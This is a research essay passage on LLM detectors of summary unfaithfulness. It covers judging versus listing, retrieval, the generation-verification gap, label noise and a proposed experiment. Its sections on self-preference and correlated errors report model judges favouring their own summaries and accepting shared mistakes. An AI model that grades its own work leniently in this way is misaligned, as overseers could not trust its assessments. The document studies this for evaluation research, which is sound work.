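*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared judging single items with listing all the correct ones. In one test, models were given a short list of words and a rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. They either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fit. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

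The models had a similar problem when they reviewed finished answer keys. They caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After Chen and colleagues subtracted false alarms on correct keys, the detection rates in one version of the test were about 30% for additions and 9% for omissions, and the omission rate wasn't clearly above zero.

The models had no trouble with the rule itself. When they wrote it as a short program, the program selected almost exactly the right words. Reasoning before answering also reduced GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01.

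Chen and colleagues tested word lists and computer code, not summaries, and no short rule determines which facts in a news story matter. A closer comparison may be their test in which models wrote checks for computer programs from ordinary descriptions. In that test, reasoning reduced the gap for a Claude Opus model from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1.

Models differ in how many facts they find in a source. When *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* had six models list the claims in the same kind of articles, GPT-4o listed an average of 22 per article and Gemma 27B listed 14. A summary that kept seven of the listed claims would cover half of a 14-item list but only about a third of a 22-item one. Listing facts first makes the search for omissions more systematic, as it did for the judges of clinical notes, but someone still has to decide which facts belong on the list.

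### Ways to shorten the work

Splitting a summary into claims makes each judgment simpler, and GPT-4 split all 130 *FABLES* summaries for about $8. Kim and colleagues traced each of 100 sampled claims back to its summary and found no added or incorrect information. But splitting doesn't shorten the source, and a judge that checks one claim at a time could easily miss errors in how the claims fit together. Readers complained about the order of events in 33% to 62% of summaries, depending on the model.

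More judgments also create more chances for false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of faithful claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 64% of faithful 20-claim summaries. A user could review the flagged claims, but a rule that rejects any summary with a flag would be far too strict.

Retrieving evidence reduces the amount of text to read, and works best when the support for a claim is in one place. In NoCha, GPT-4o judged 28% of the pairs correctly with five retrieved excerpts, 44% with 25 excerpts, 50% with 50 excerpts, and 56% with the whole book. The excerpts averaged 285 words, so even five were much longer than a sentence or two.

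*LongNovel* combined splitting with retrieval and accepted a summary only if every segment passed. At 100,000 tokens, this lowered DeepSeek-V3's balanced accuracy from 67% to 50%, probably because its mistakes on single segments accumulated. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy rose only from 74% to 75%. A detector therefore seems to need high accuracy on small pieces before splitting and retrieval can help it with long texts.

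Retrieval can look more effective on common benchmarks than it would be on a novel. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) examined the reasoning needed for nine datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Most cases required finding direct evidence, and few required combining several sentences or working with numbers.

Requiring the writer to cite a supporting passage for each claim could save the most work. A checker could then read the cited passages and reject any claim without an adequate citation, instead of searching the whole source for support. This would make invented details such as the 1974 building date much easier to catch. The writer would have to find the passages, but it is reading the source anyway.

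Checking claims against selected quotations could take much less reading than checking them against the whole book. The quotations that the *FABLES* readers collected averaged 195 tokens per claim, or about 4,700 for a typical summary, compared with 121,000 for a typical book. But when GPT-4 Turbo judged claims from these quotations alone, it caught most of the unfaithful claims but also rejected about half of the faithful ones. Many quotations lacked context, such as who "she" was. For 107 claims, the readers couldn't find any quotation that showed whether the claim was faithful.

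Models can also struggle to find the right passage. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) gave models a whole novel and a piece of criticism with a quotation missing, then asked them to supply the quotation. The models often produced too much text and had trouble with subtle literary cues. Citations are therefore likely to help more with news stories and reports that state their facts directly than with claims about a whole book. They also don't show what a summary has left out.

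### Facts recalled from memory

Checking has a clearer advantage when a model answers from memory. *The Future of Facts* distinguishes this case from computational problems such as 3-SAT and from matters of taste, where people can recognize great writing they couldn't produce. A model must recall a name to answer "What is the capital of France?", but the name is already given in "Is Paris the capital of France?"

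To study this difference, the researchers taught eight small and medium-sized open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models generally learned to confirm an answer before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real facts, recognizing some older stock prices and basketball scores more reliably than they could recall them.

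A language model doesn't need to recall facts to write a summary, because it has the source text. Giving a detector a finished summary therefore saves it much less work than giving it a possible answer to a factual question, which it would otherwise have to recall. The detector still has to find the relevant passages in the source and compare them with the summary's claims.

Recognition can also mislead a detector. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models produced only the new version but often confirmed both. If a source gives a new closing date for a pool and a summary gives the old one, a detector that relies on recognition could accept the old date.

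## Why the measured gaps between checking and writing are small

A detector has to do much of the same reading as a writer, so its advantage may be small. But the measured gap can also be small when the detector is good. The writer may make few errors, noisy labels may hide part of the gain, the detector may repeat the writer's misreadings, or the task may be so easy that help hardly matters.

### Few errors left to remove

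OpenAI's GD gap is the improvement in a writer's output when a detector picks one of two samples. Suppose each summary is faithful with probability *p*, independently of the other, and the detector picks the faithful one from a mixed pair with probability *q*. The chosen summary is faithful in two cases:

- Both summaries are faithful, which has probability p².
- Only one is faithful, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and the detector picks it.

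Without a detector, the share of faithful summaries is *p*. The gain is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p)q − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The factor p(1 − p) depends only on the writer, and the factor 2q − 1 depends only on the detector. The table shows the gain in percentage points for a detector with q = 0.8.

| Faithful before selection | Gain | Gain with a perfect detector | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
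| 50% | 15.0 | 25.0 | 30% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 16.0 | 48% |
| 94% | 3.4 | 5.6 | 56% |

The same detector removes a larger share of a good writer's errors but produces a much smaller gain. As win rates, the first row would be 57.5% and the last 51.7%, and a win rate of 51.7% is easy to mistake for no effect.

Drawing more samples doesn't help much when the writer is already good. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calculates the gain from drawing answers until a checker accepts one. With a detector that accepts 80% of faithful summaries and 20% of unfaithful ones, the gain would be 30 points for the writer whose summaries are faithful 50% of the time, but only 4.4 points for the writer at 94%.

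The gain is smaller still if the errors cluster on difficult texts. Suppose a writer always summarizes 88% of texts faithfully and succeeds half the time on the other 12%. Its average is still 94%, but fewer pairs are mixed, so the gain from two samples falls from 3.4 points to 1.8.

A lack of errors can't explain the small gaps in OpenAI's 2022 experiment. People found no flaw in just over 30% of the best models' summaries. If p is the share without flaws, p(1 − p) is 0.21 at 30%, close to its maximum of 0.25. A lack of errors matters much more for newer models such as GPT-5, which had an error rate of about 6% per sentence in VeriGray.

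*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar name for a different quantity, the share of questions on which a model produces at least one correct answer but the checker picks a wrong one. With two samples, that share is 2p(1 − p)(1 − q), or 2.3 points in the last row of the table. A better checker makes this gap smaller but OpenAI's GD gap larger.

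### Noisy labels

Saunders and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed on about 75% of comparisons between summaries. If two people are each right with probability *a* and make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.75

The solution above one half is a = 0.854, so each person is right about 85% of the time. If the true win rate is *w*, the measured rate is

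a × w + (1 − a)(1 − w) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

Here 2a − 1 is 0.71, so the measured win rate is about 71% as far from 50% as the true win rate. A true win rate of 60% appears as about 57%.

Having several people judge each comparison would move the estimate from 57% towards 60%. Under the same assumptions, the majority vote of three people would give 58.8%, and that of five would give 59.5%. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 57% more precise.

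The 71% depends on why people disagree. If half of the comparisons were true ties that people decided at random, and they were always right about the rest, they would also agree 75% of the time. The measured win rate would then be the full 60%, since a tie counts as half a win.

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose everyone makes the same mistake on 10% of comparisons, and people make independent mistakes on the rest. Agreement of 75% then means each person is right only 75% of the time, and a true rate of 60% is measured as 55%. Even a very large panel would measure 58%, because its members would still share those mistakes.

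Saunders and colleagues warned that their measurements would be especially unreliable if people missed flaws systematically. For example, people tend to accept summaries that are mostly right, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that they do the same with single sentences. A detector may therefore get no credit for preferring the summary without a small error.

Shared mistakes can also make a gap look too large. OpenAI trained its detector on verdicts from the same group of contractors who judged the results, so the detector may have learned some of their mistakes and scored better for repeating them.

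### Errors that the writer and the detector share

A detector that repeats the writer's misreadings has a lower *q*. Suppose a detector shares the misreading in the bad summary in a third of mixed pairs. If it picks the faithful summary in 20% of those pairs and 80% of the rest, its overall *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.6. For a writer that is faithful half of the time, the gain falls from 15 points to 5.

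Repeated misreadings also leave fewer mixed pairs, in which one summary is faithful and the other is not. In those that remain, the model has written one faithful summary, so it can compare the two versions to find what to check. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on checking long tasks, lists this as one reason a model can catch its own errors. Another is that a checker can look up one specific claim in the source, while a writer has to attend to everything at once.

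Researchers have mostly studied a related problem, *self-preference*, in which a model rates its own text too highly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles, half from XSum and half from CNN/Daily Mail. Each model then chose the better of two summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the order changed, and even GPT-4 reversed 25%.

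All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people. GPT-4 could identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, self-preference increased as recognition improved.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't controlled for the summaries' true quality, so some of the models' preference for their own summaries may have been deserved. It couldn't all have been deserved, because two models sometimes each preferred their own summary of the same article. The models judged quality in general, so the study doesn't show how often they accepted their own unfaithful statements.

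Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated the test with a control. They took cases in which GPT-5 had rated the judge's own summary worse than an alternative, and replaced that summary with another model's that had also lost to the same alternative.

| Judge and articles | Support for its own worse summary | Support for another model's worse summary |
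|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5, CNN | 47% | 69% |
| GPT-4, XSum | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, XSum | 50% | 70% |

The judges gave their own worse summaries about half of their support, but they gave other models' worse summaries even more. They seem to have had trouble judging these cases whoever wrote the summary, rather than favoring their own. There were only 59 to 173 cases per row, and GPT-5's ratings may contain errors. Across nine datasets, most of them not about summaries, Roytburg and colleagues found that only about 10% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

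Other recent results suggest that self-preference is usually small and varies between models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the research and attributes much of the effect to style. It cites a test by Yang and colleagues in which eight of 20 judges favoured their own text and nine favoured other models' text. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that most models showed less self-preference in summarization than in open-ended questions. On faithfulness, Mistral Large was unusually biased towards its own work, and Llama 3 8B was unusually biased against its own.

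The evidence on shared misreadings comes mostly from other tasks. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models used as judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company or family.

Lu and colleagues compared having a model's answers checked by the same model, a related model or an unrelated one. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, but not on summaries. Models improved least when they checked their own answers and most when an unrelated model checked them. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

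One reason may be that newer models already check their work while writing. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check then has less to add, so the measured gap shrinks and understates how much checking improves the output.

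The evidence closest to document checking is less clear. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. GPT-5.4 did not do significantly better than Claude in a fresh session, but the two found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 weren't significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Because the errors were planted, the test doesn't show whether Claude repeats its own misreadings.

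Using a different model doesn't make the errors independent either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the errors of ten model judges had an average correlation of 0.21. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies.

### Tasks that people can already judge

Saunders and colleagues said their task left little room for help because people could evaluate a summary within about ten minutes. This matters most for the experiments in which people looked for flaws with and without critiques. If someone would have found an error in two minutes anyway, a critique that points it out doesn't change the result.

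The ease of the task matters less for the GD gap, which depends on whether the detector can distinguish the model's good summaries from its bad ones. A task can be easy for people but hard for models, as this one was in 2022, when most of the models' summaries had flaws. An easy task reduces the GD gap mainly when the model makes few errors writing the summaries.

### What harder texts and better labels would change

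| Cause of a small gap | With harder texts | With better labels |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors left to remove | Weaker, as long as many summaries are still faithful | Unchanged |
| Noisy labels | Probably stronger | Much weaker |
| Errors shared by writer and detector | Probably stronger | Unchanged |
| A task that people find easy | Gone | Unchanged |

Harder texts can lower *q* as well as *p*. In *LongNovel*, detectors did well on wrong numbers but had the most trouble when a summary changed the order of events or what caused them. Suppose that moving from news items to novels lowers the share of faithful summaries from 94% to 70% and the detector's *q* from 0.80 to 0.58. The gain would be 3.4 points in both cases, even though far more of the novel summaries would contain errors.

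Better labels would reveal more of a gain that already exists, but they wouldn't stop a detector from misreading the source. Using a checker from a different model family might help with misreading, though Hossain and colleagues found correlated errors, which suggests that it would solve only part of the problem.

### An experiment to separate the causes

No published experiment on summaries seems to separate these causes. A new experiment could do so with two models of similar ability and two sets of texts, such as short news items and long reports.

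1. *Write.* Each model writes several summaries of every text, so that the researchers can measure how often it is faithful and whether its errors cluster on the same texts.
2. *Label.* Two people label each summary independently under normal conditions. A separate panel then labels it slowly, with written evidence for every claim and without seeing any model's verdict.
3. *Choose.* Both models pick the more faithful summary from every mixed pair, in a fresh session and in both orders. They do this for A's pairs and for B's.
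4. *Help.* Other people judge a sample of the pairs, half of them with model-written critiques, while the researchers record their accuracy and time.

Looking only at mixed pairs measures *q* directly, however few errors the writer makes. If *q* is high but the overall gain is small, the writer made few errors to remove. If the measured gain rises when the panel's labels replace the ordinary ones, noise in the ordinary labels was making the gain look smaller. If critiques help people with the long reports but not with the news items, the short texts were too easy for critiques to make a difference.

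Shared errors would show up as a difference in accuracy between checking one's own work and checking the other model's. Suppose A picks correctly in 76% of its own pairs and 82% of B's, while B picks correctly in 74% of its own and 80% of A's. The averages are 75% for their own pairs and 81% for the other model's. Both averages include each model once as writer and once as detector, so the 6-point difference can't come from one model being a better detector or making more obvious errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) makes a similar adjustment when testing whether models answering medical image questions accept their own wrong answers more often than other models'.

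Rewriting both summaries of each pair in the same style would help distinguish shared misreadings from a preference for familiar wording. If the 6 points remained, shared misreadings would be the more likely cause. The panel would have to check that the rewriting hadn't added or removed any errors.

The main obstacle is the amount of labelling. The researchers would need roughly 740 mixed pairs, with one faithful and one unfaithful summary each, for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. They would have to label about 1,500 pairs to find that many if the writers were faithful half of the time, and about 6,600 if the writers were faithful 94% of the time. Using detectors to find likely mixed pairs would save most of the labelling, but it would favour errors that detectors can already find.
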